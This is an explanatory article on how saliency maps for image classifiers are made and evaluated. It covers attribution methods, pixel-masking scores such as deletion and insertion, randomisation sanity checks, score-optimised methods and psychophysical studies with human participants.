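# Testing saliency maps for image classifiers with and without human participants

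## Saliency maps and the meanings of a good explanation

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". Most classifiers are now neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing about why a picture got a given answer by inspecting them. The most common way to explain an answer is with a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of the image for its importance to that answer and is usually shown as a heat map over the original. An algorithm that produces these maps is called an attribution method. Researchers have proposed many such methods and cite them heavily. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, counted about 23,500 citations for the method Grad-CAM alone. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a classifier, and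 a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

Two attribution methods can give very different maps for the same answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog next to several maps of the evidence for "tiger cat". The map from guided backpropagation, an earlier method, resembles a crisp line drawing of both animals, and its map for "boxer" looks almost identical. Grad-CAM's map is a soft blob that covers the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

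Unlike the line drawing, Grad-CAM tells the two classes apart, and its blob nearly coincides with a map that Selvaraju and colleagues made by covering parts of the photograph and recording the classifier's response. But the blob is too coarse to show why the network answered "tiger cat" and not some other kind of cat, while the line drawing picks out the stripes. The photograph also doesn't rule out that the dog affected the score. Closer inspection does little to settle which map is better, because a map can look sensible yet depend little on the classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier sanity checks in which some methods' maps proved insensitive to the network's parameters.

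### How the maps are made

Eight attribution methods recur in the experiments that compare maps. Six of them work from the inside of the network.

The plain gradient method extends an idea from linear classifiers, where the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated it as linear for small changes to the image being explained. If $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$, the weights are the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial I$ evaluated at that image, and each pixel's importance is the largest absolute weight across its colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

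Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) let the backward signal through a ReLU only where both the forward input and the returning signal are positive. This removes everything that would lower the activation under study and leaves sharp edges. They point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

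SmoothGrad reduces speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each and averaging the maps. It can also be combined with other gradient methods. The benefit *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports for those combinations is better "visual coherence", which describes how the maps look.

Integrated Gradients addresses a different fault. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example, and their cure is to add up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the real image $x$:

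$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $i$ indexes the pixel values. In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The drawback is that the scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets a score of zero, however much the classifier's output depends on it.

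Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score itself, rather than its derivative, back through the network. Each unit divides the share it received among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the shares reach the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different maps, because the shares depend on each network's internal structure.

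Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern turned up. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each grid $A^k$, average it over the grid's $Z$ cells to get one weight per grid, and add up the weighted grids, keeping only the positive part:

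$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the networks they used, the result has 14 by 14 cells. Stretched to the size of the photograph, it becomes the blob.

Occlusion and LIME use only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowers the probability of "pomeranian", and the network predicts "tennis ball" if the ball is still visible. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's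 probability each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches were present, giving more weight to samples close to the original image. The patches with the largest weights in the linear model form the map.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. For a husky that the classifier misclassified as a wolf, the LIME map highlights the snow.

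The snow map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier relied on. (Some papers call this fidelity or correctness.) It lacks plausibility, which is how well a map matches what a person would point to or find convincing, since anyone asked to justify "wolf" would point to the animal. A map that outlined the muzzle would be plausible but unfaithful. Usefulness is how much a map improves people's measured performance on a task, so it depends on the task. The snow map would not help a hiker tell whether the animal is a wolf, but it is very useful for deciding whether to trust the classifier, and most of the graduate students who saw such maps then named the snow.

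*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, did much to sharpen the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. It also shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would reflect nothing of how the model reached its answers. The same could be done with images by highlighting a random patch of the object when the classifier is right and of the background when it is wrong. No real attribution method does this, but Jacovi and Goldberg's point also holds in weaker cases, because any correlation between how good a map looks and whether the classifier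 is right will help users.

A map can also be faithful to the model without helping its user. Suppose a classifier tells huskies from other dogs by their fur, and an accurate map highlights the fur. Someone who wants to know why the answer was "husky" and not "shih-tzu" learns that the classifier used the fur, but not what about the fur mattered. The map is even less help to someone who wonders why the answer was a dog and not a cat. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, use a similar example to argue that most maps show only why the model chose a class, when users often want to know why it chose that class over another. They find no consensus on whether an explanation should be faithful to the model, useful to its user or close to human reasoning.

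Some researchers put plausibility first. *There is More to Attention* (2025) compares maps with records of where people looked in the image, and argues that such comparisons should take precedence over other criteria because the maps are meant for human readers. This seems wrong whenever a map is used to check the classifier itself. The snow map would score badly against human gaze, even though it exposes the classifier's fault. Sundararajan and colleagues give a milder example, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. A test that rewards only pixels on the insect counts the leaf as an error, although the leaf may well have helped the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case in which trusting an explanation because it is plausible could do real damage. A judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation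 unrelated to how the model arrived at it.

Faithfulness is also difficult to judge. Ribeiro and colleagues knew what their classifier relied on because they had planted the snow, but nobody knows this for an ordinary classifier. People cannot find out by inspecting the map, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. They add that no map is completely faithful, because simplification loses information, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful a map is and for which inputs.

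### Tests with experts, with lay people and with nobody

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do all or part of the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations written by humans as a baseline.

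Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task that large numbers of lay participants can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They might also do forward simulation, which means predicting the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants and instead takes a formula as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure being used, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments would be unethical. They left open which formulas can serve as proxies for which real tasks.

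It would be convenient if the three levels matched the three properties. They do not.

| Test | Who takes part | Property it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding pixels and recording the classifier's output | nobody | faithfulness |
| Overlap with an object outline | nobody, but people drew the outline | plausibility |
| Ratings, or a choice between two maps | lay people or students | plausibility |
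| Forward simulation | mostly lay people | usefulness |
| Diagnosis with and without a map | experts | usefulness |

The third row causes the most confusion, because a study with participants is easily mistaken for a study of usefulness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps on five-point scales for whether they gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust in it. The ratings had no right or wrong answers, so the study measures how convincing the maps were. Forward simulation is harder to place than the table suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways to test faithfulness, since a map misleads people about the classifier if they infer the wrong answer from it. But a map could also give the answer away by a trick like the punctuation marks, and people would then succeed whether or not the map was faithful.

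### Rank the pixels, then hide or show some

Tests with and without people often rank an image's pixels by their score in the map, then hide either the top-ranked fraction or everything else. In a masking test, the altered image is fed back to the classifier. Elisha and colleagues, for example, black out the top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, record the classifier's output at each step and measure the area under the curve. If the map is faithful, removing its top pixels should make the classifier's confidence fall sharply early on, giving a low deletion score. Adding the top pixels first should make confidence rise early, giving a high insertion score.

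The same altered image can be shown to a person, who then says what it shows or predicts the classifier's output. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) illustrates how much such images can differ by reducing a photograph of a lighthouse to the top 5% according to three methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. On a 14-by-14 grid, 5% is about ten cells, so Grad-CAM tends to leave one or two recognisable patches. Integrated Gradients scores every pixel separately and can leave thousands of scattered dots, which may affect a classifier and a person very differently.

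Ranking pixels also discards how much importance a map gives each one. Two maps that put the pixels in the same order get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the importance to a single spot and the other spreads it evenly, a difference that a person looking at the two heat maps would notice at once. Occlusion and LIME already work by hiding pieces of the image and measuring how the output changes, so a masking test measures them on something close to what they compute.

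Published studies conflict on whether masking tests and experiments with people favor the same maps. *ConEx* (2026), evaluating the attribution method it proposes, reports that its maps beat older ones on insertion, deletion and an evaluation of understandability, and takes this as support for the idea that faithfulness can help comprehension. Müller reviewed 68 user studies and argues that computed measures typically diverge from what such studies find. Kares and colleagues compared LIME, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM in a study with 166 participants. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven computed measures, but the people who saw Grad-CAM's maps made the best estimates of how often the classifier was right.

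## The case for testing without people

In the study by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation did well on computed measures, while people did better with Grad-CAM. The argument for relying on the computed measures is that people cannot know which map is right, even though they are the ones who read the maps. Anyone who presents a saliency map is claiming that a classifier relied on certain pixels, and whether that is true does not depend on how the map looks to a reader. Researchers can check the claim by changing those pixels and recording what happens to the classifier's output.

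In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue for "keeping humans out of the loop" because a classifier may detect cows by the grass around them, or cars partly by the road. A test that rewards maps for staying inside a box around the car would count the road as an error. In one of their examples, a classifier reports a cow as well as sheep in a photograph that contains no cow, and the map for "cow" covers the one black sheep. People could not have marked a cow in that photograph for comparison with the map.

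Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition. Their example is a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit matches its outline perfectly but is useless as an explanation, because it doesn't show what separates a 3 from an 8. A better map marks the gaps on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

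*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) describes a network that was trained to find fractures in X-rays but seems to have relied on the plaster cast. People who know where the bone is broken would probably rate a saliency map that highlights the cast below a persuasive one that highlights the break, even though the map of the cast is the one that would show a hospital what the network relied on.

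This argument is only that people's reactions are poor evidence of what the classifier used, which is a question of faithfulness. Whether a faithful map helps anyone is a separate question. Computed tests also take far fewer resources than studies with people. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one workstation to run two configurations of their test on 5,040 images each, and evaluations in 2026 cover 50,000 images.

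### Pixel flipping

The oldest masking test of this kind began with black-and-white images, where a researcher can remove a pixel's information by flipping it to the other colour. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by their scores in the map.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked square with random colours and record the classifier's score for its original answer.
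3. Overwrite the next square as well, record the score again, and continue for $L$ steps.

Write $x^{(0)}$ for the original image, $x^{(k)}$ for the image with $k$ squares overwritten, and $f$ for the classifier's score. The quality of the maps is the average drop in score:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all test images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A steeper fall in the score leaves more area above the curve, so higher values are better.

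Samek and colleagues overwrote 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, about 16% of its area. They repeated this ten times with new random colours and used three collections of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three, and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, came closest to it. The plain gradient did poorly, and on one collection it did worse than overwriting squares in random order. Samek and colleagues explain that a gradient identifies small changes that would make a picture look more or less like a car, not what makes it look like a car now.

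The same group developed the test and the winning method. They reply that the test uses nothing specific to relevance propagation, since it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by their relevance to the answer. That seems fair, though a comparison designed by someone else would be more reassuring. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still includes the measure among the criteria it compares.

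### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues changed the procedure in two ways. They keep removing pixels until nothing of the image is left, and they also run the process in reverse, adding the top-ranked pixels to an image without detail. Let $M_k$ be a mask that equals 1 on the $k$ top-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere, let $I$ be the photograph, and let $I_0$ be the image that supplies the fill values. The two sequences of altered images are:

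$$I^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}} = (1-M_k)\odot I + M_k \odot I_0, \qquad I^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}} = M_k\odot I + (1-M_k) \odot I_0$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Petsiuk and colleagues use black for $I_0$ in deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph in insertion, and the scores are sensitive to this choice. If $h_k$ is the classifier's confidence in its original answer after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives the area under the curve:

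$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

This area is the deletion score for the first sequence and the insertion score for the second.

As an example, take an image with only four patches, and two maps that rank the patches differently. Removing patches in the order that each map gives might produce these confidences:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
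| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For map A, the average heights of the four strips under the curve are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.075. They add up to 1.275, and each strip is a quarter wide, so the deletion score is about 0.32. For map B, the heights are 0.85, 0.70, 0.375 and 0.10, which give a score of about 0.51. Map A's score is better because it is lower. Both curves begin and end at the same values, because the order of removal makes no difference when all the patches are present or all are gone. Map A also has the better AOPC, 0.55 compared with 0.40.

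The insertion score requires new measurements, because deleting map A's top patch leaves the classifier with the other three, while inserting it gives the classifier that patch alone. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of whether pixels are necessary for the answer and insertion as a test of whether they are sufficient. The two scores can disagree. In a photograph of two similar dogs, either dog may be enough for the answer "dog", so neither is necessary. A map that ranks one dog first and the other last could then get an excellent insertion score, but its deletion curve would stay high almost to the end.

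Both scores also depend on things other than the map. If the classifier starts with a confidence of 0.30, even a poor map will usually get a low deletion score, so scores are comparable only between maps of the same images for the same classifier. A subtler problem is that a single ranking can express only so much. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that one ranking can be optimal at every step if the best set of $n$ pixels always lies inside the best set of $n+1$. This condition may well fail. For "bicycle", the best single patch might be the frame, and the best pair might be the two wheels. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many classifiers, but anyone who displays importance as one graded heat map also assumes it.

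*RISE* also introduced an attribution method of that name. It shows the classifier thousands of copies of the image with random parts dimmed out. A pixel's importance is the classifier's average confidence over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with three other methods on two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
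|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which is encouraging, although the gap between LIME and Grad-CAM is sometimes tiny. Every method has a better deletion score on VGG16 and a better insertion score on ResNet50, which probably reflects the classifiers more than the maps. RISE's lead is unsurprising because the method builds its maps by masking, as occlusion and LIME do, so the scores were not entirely neutral even in 2018.

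### Maps that survive a random network

Another kind of test, which needs no participants and hides no pixels, checks whether saliency maps change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map for a bird looks like the trained network's map, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

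In their second check, they randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of those images right, which it could only do by memorising them. It did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Their analogy is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it wasn't explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

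Adebayo and colleagues ran the first check on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and both checks on small networks that classify digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, failed because their maps showed no change however much of the network was random.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline remained visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many of the network's layers. When they ignored the sign of the scores, the ranking of the pixels also stayed similar. But when they kept the sign, which distinguishes evidence for the answer from evidence against it, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. A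 person comparing the two maps by eye would see the same bird and miss the change in the signed ranking.

The bird remains visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient term by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a digit's black background stays at zero, so even random gradients produce a speckled picture of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, a classical filter that involves no classifier, produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps. Someone who sees the edges of a bird highlighted next to the word "junco" can easily take them for the reason for the classifier's answer.

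The checks can rule a method out, but passing them proves little. A pattern of noise computed from the network's weights would pass, since it would change whenever the weights did. The result also depends on the measure used to compare maps. Adebayo and colleagues used four, and on one of them, which compares local structure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

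A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They start with a small network that has one layer of $N$ filters $w_i$ and output weights $V_i$ for the chosen class, all random. For a patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation computes roughly

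$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i,0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i^{\top}y>0]\;w_i \;\approx\; c\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The factor $\mathbf{1}[w_i^{\top}y>0]$ keeps only the filters that respond to the patch. Filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, so their sum looks like the patch. The factor $\max(V_i,0)$ removes the negative weights, which would otherwise cancel the positive ones. Putting all the patches back together recovers the photograph, whichever class one asks about. In the plain gradient, the weights keep both signs, the terms cancel, and what remains is noise.

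The recovery is only partial in a trained network, because the early layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. But this filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues made maps of two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 photographs and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the classifier labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient's map a great deal but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

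A guided backpropagation map carries some information about the trained network, namely which image patches get through its early layers, but very little about why the network chose one class over another. The crisp line drawing of a cat that makes the method attractive comes mostly from the photograph. This verdict is slightly milder than that of Adebayo and colleagues.

These results count heavily against judging faithfulness by eye. Englebert and colleagues nevertheless call visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing saliency methods and hold that deletion and insertion should never replace it. They are right that the scores are imperfect, partly because masked images look unlike natural photographs, but a viewer who can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's is a poor substitute. Tests without people can also disagree with each other. Guided backpropagation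 fails the sanity checks, although it did well on the computed measures of Kares and colleagues.

### Methods built to score well

Comparisons of attribution methods now rely heavily on computed scores. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight classifiers without participants, measuring faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and the computation required. They found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier that treats an image as a sequence of patches. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests for each kind of network, which is practical only if the tests are cheap.

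Researchers now also use the scores to design methods, not only to judge finished ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes an attribution method called HSIC, used deletion and insertion scores to compare settings for the method. A finer grid gave sharper maps and better deletion scores, while a coarser grid gave better insertion scores. RISE, which produces more diffuse maps, did best on insertion, and HSIC did best on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because its altered images stay closer to the original photograph. This argument is reasonable, but it also favours the score on which HSIC did best.

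Two methods from 2026 go further and train a neural network to produce maps with good scores. One of them, AHA, from *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), is trained to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. Both scores depend on sorting the pixels, and sorting changes in jumps, which leaves no gradient to train on. AHA therefore replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation in which a region can belong partly to the top $k$. The trained network produces a map in about 16 milliseconds. On one vision transformer, averaged over three fill values, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, against 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. Three extra optimisation steps on each image improved AHA's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

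Møller and colleagues train a network called Ra-NEM on a similar objective. For each training image, they pick several values of $k$ at random, mask the image according to the top $k$ pixels, and adjust the network to keep the classifier's confidence high. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the highest insertion score minus deletion score, although it came fifth on VGG16. They argue that if one wants a map to be faithful in the sense of these curves, it makes sense to optimise the curves directly.

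Schinagl and colleagues themselves call the scores proxies, so training a method on them doesn't necessarily make its maps more faithful. A good deletion score used to count as evidence because a method designed without regard to the score had few ways to do well except by finding the pixels that mattered to the classifier. A method trained on the score can also do well by finding whatever else changes the classifier's output. Its high score shows that the training worked, but is much weaker evidence that the map is faithful.

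Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this danger in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They searched for a mask that would make a classifier give a chosen answer while revealing as little of the image as possible. For a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, they found a mask that made the classifier answer "limousine", although there was no limousine in the photograph. The search had found a faint pattern that fools the classifier, much like the disturbance that caused the panda to be classified as a hat. They then added a rule that a unit in the network may respond to the masked image only if it also responded to the original, and could no longer produce the answer "limousine".

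Schinagl and colleagues take precautions for the same reason. They warn that training on single pixels could lead the network to exploit such artefacts, so they mask whole blocks, vary the blocks' size and position at random, and penalise isolated peaks. They also tested AHA on measures it had not trained on. MAS takes into account how much importance a map gives each region, as well as the order in which it ranks them. ROAD fills the removed regions with a noisy estimate from their surroundings. The table gives their results for AHA, MDA (an earlier method that optimises masking scores separately for each image) and two methods that don't optimise masking scores. Higher scores are better throughout.

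| Method | Optimises masking scores | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | yes | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | yes | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | no | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | no | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |

AHA also comes first on ROAD, so its advantage is more than an artefact of its training. But its lead over TIS, which is large on insertion minus deletion, nearly disappears on ROAD. MDA beats TIS on insertion minus deletion but loses to it on ROAD. The simplest explanation is that optimisation raised the scores more than it improved the maps, though ROAD could be the flawed measure. MDA's first place on MAS is weak evidence either way, because MDA optimises the size of the saliency values as well as their order.

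All three measures are masking tests, so they may miss the same flaws, as may one of the extra checks on Ra-NEM. That check measures how much of an image must be blacked out, starting with the most important parts, before the classifier's answer changes. On ResNet50, 17% was enough with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE, but blacking out was also part of Ra-NEM's training. Ra-NEM also passed the randomisation check, which is more independent. When Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.05).

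AHA couldn't pass that check in its basic form. Once trained, its network computes the map from the image and the class alone, so randomising the classifier's weights wouldn't change the map until somebody retrained AHA or ran the extra optimisation steps. Schinagl and colleagues instead cite AHA's good overlap with object outlines as a sign that its maps aren't an artefact of the training objective. This is an odd defence for a method built on deletion and insertion, because Petsiuk and colleagues introduced those scores on the grounds that a classifier may rely on the road rather than the car.

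A better check is to train a classifier to rely on a known feature, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow. Schinagl and colleagues further trained an already trained classifier on photographs in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. AHA had learned from the original classifier, and its first map marked the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The map shifted to the circle as they ran up to five optimisation steps against the altered classifier. The demonstration is small, with only a few images of one class, but the researchers knew what a faithful map should show before they computed any score.

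## The case for testing with people

AHA's map of the white circle is valuable because a person who sees it can notice the fault and correct the classifier. If everyone who looked at the map overlooked the circle, the map would be just as faithful, but there would be little point in computing it. Researchers who test maps with people reason that an explanation exists to help someone, so they judge its quality by what that person can do with it.

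Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, hold that interpretability is "inherently tied to a human observer". They argue that people who intuitively understand a classifier's answer use it to make faster and more accurate decisions, and that an experiment can measure both speed and accuracy. They accept that computed scores are easier to scale and reproduce, but object that nobody knows what a good score is worth until somebody has compared it with what people do. Müller adds that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier relied on, but not how it used the information there. Viewers have to work out the rest, and hiding pixels from the classifier can't test whether they succeed.

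The case for testing with people is compatible with the argument that people are poor judges of faithfulness. In a good experiment, participants don't have to judge which map is faithful, because they do a task that has right and wrong answers and the researcher counts how many they get right.

### What psychophysics adds to a questionnaire

When a questionnaire asks people to rate a map's clarity from 1 to 5, two people who find the map equally clear may give it different ratings. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, avoids this problem. The experimenter changes the stimulus in known steps and records whether people respond correctly at each step. In tests of saliency maps, the experimenter usually varies the share of top-ranked pixels left visible.

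The curve that relates performance to stimulus strength is the psychometric function. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, uses a common form of it:

$$P(x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the stimulus. The threshold $\alpha$ sets where the curve rises, and the slope $\beta$ sets how steeply. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the performance of someone who sees nothing useful, which is 0.5 when people must choose between two answers. The lapse rate $\lambda$ allows for mistakes on easy images, such as pressing the wrong button. *The psychometric function* (2001) describes how to fit such curves by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, and how to check the fit.

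Suppose that people choose between "angry" and "happy", that $\lambda$ is 0.02, and that $x$ counts doublings of the share of visible pixels, with a slope of 2. Map A has its threshold at 10% of the pixels and map B at 20%. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Pixels shown | 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 51% | 74% | 92% | 98% |
| Map B | 50% | 56% | 74% | 96% |

People need twice as many pixels with map B, but an experiment that tested only the 2.5% level or only the 60% level would hardly detect the difference. This is the main reason for using several levels.

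Biessmann and Refiano used ten levels: 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and 60% of the pixels. Each level shows roughly 1.3 times as many pixels as the one before. They justify this logarithmic spacing with the Weber-Fechner law, which says that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios feel like equal steps. Many psychologists now prefer a power law, but equal ratios are sensible under that law too, because five more percentage points double what a person can see at 5% but change little at 55%.

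Response time can reveal differences in effort that accuracy misses. If people reach the same accuracy with two maps but take longer with one of them, that map is probably harder to use. But response time is hard to interpret alone. In Biessmann and Refiano's experiment, people answered quickly when they saw almost nothing, because they had given up. They took longest when they saw around 15% of the pixels, and sped up again once they had recognised the expression.

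The experiment also has weaknesses that a repeat could fix. Each of the 62 participants saw ten faces with each of three attribution methods, and every face appeared at all ten levels, from least to most visible. Someone who recognised a face at 19% could give the same answer at 26%. They could also remember the face when it came back with another method's map, though the random order of trials should have spread this advantage across the methods.

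A further problem is that participants could answer "I don't know", so a cautious person will appear to have seen less than a bold one even if both saw the same thing. With 6% of the pixels visible, participants gave this answer 1,197 times out of 1,860.

### Recognise, predict or check

Experiments with saliency maps mostly use one of three tasks.

| Task | What the participant sees | Right response |
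|---|---|---|
| Recognise a masked image | only the pixels that the map ranks highest | the true class |
| Predict the classifier | the image and usually a map, but not the classifier's answer | whatever the classifier answered |
| Check the classifier's answer | the image, the answer and usually a map | accept a correct answer, reject a wrong one |

Recognising a masked image is the closest human counterpart to a masking test, because the person takes the classifier's place. Müller found that the choice of attribution method mattered most in this task, which makes it a sensitive way to compare methods. But the task is not much like real use, where people can see the whole image. It could also reward an attribution method for picking out the edges of a face, which would help people recognise the expression even if the classifier had made no use of those edges.

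In forward simulation, participants predict the classifier's output. The Utility score measures how much saliency maps improve these predictions. The task works only if the classifier gets some of the images wrong. Otherwise, participants can succeed by naming what they see, and the map can't improve their predictions.

Checking a classifier's answer is the task most like that of a doctor deciding whether to follow a classifier's diagnosis. Researchers usually measure human-AI team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right.

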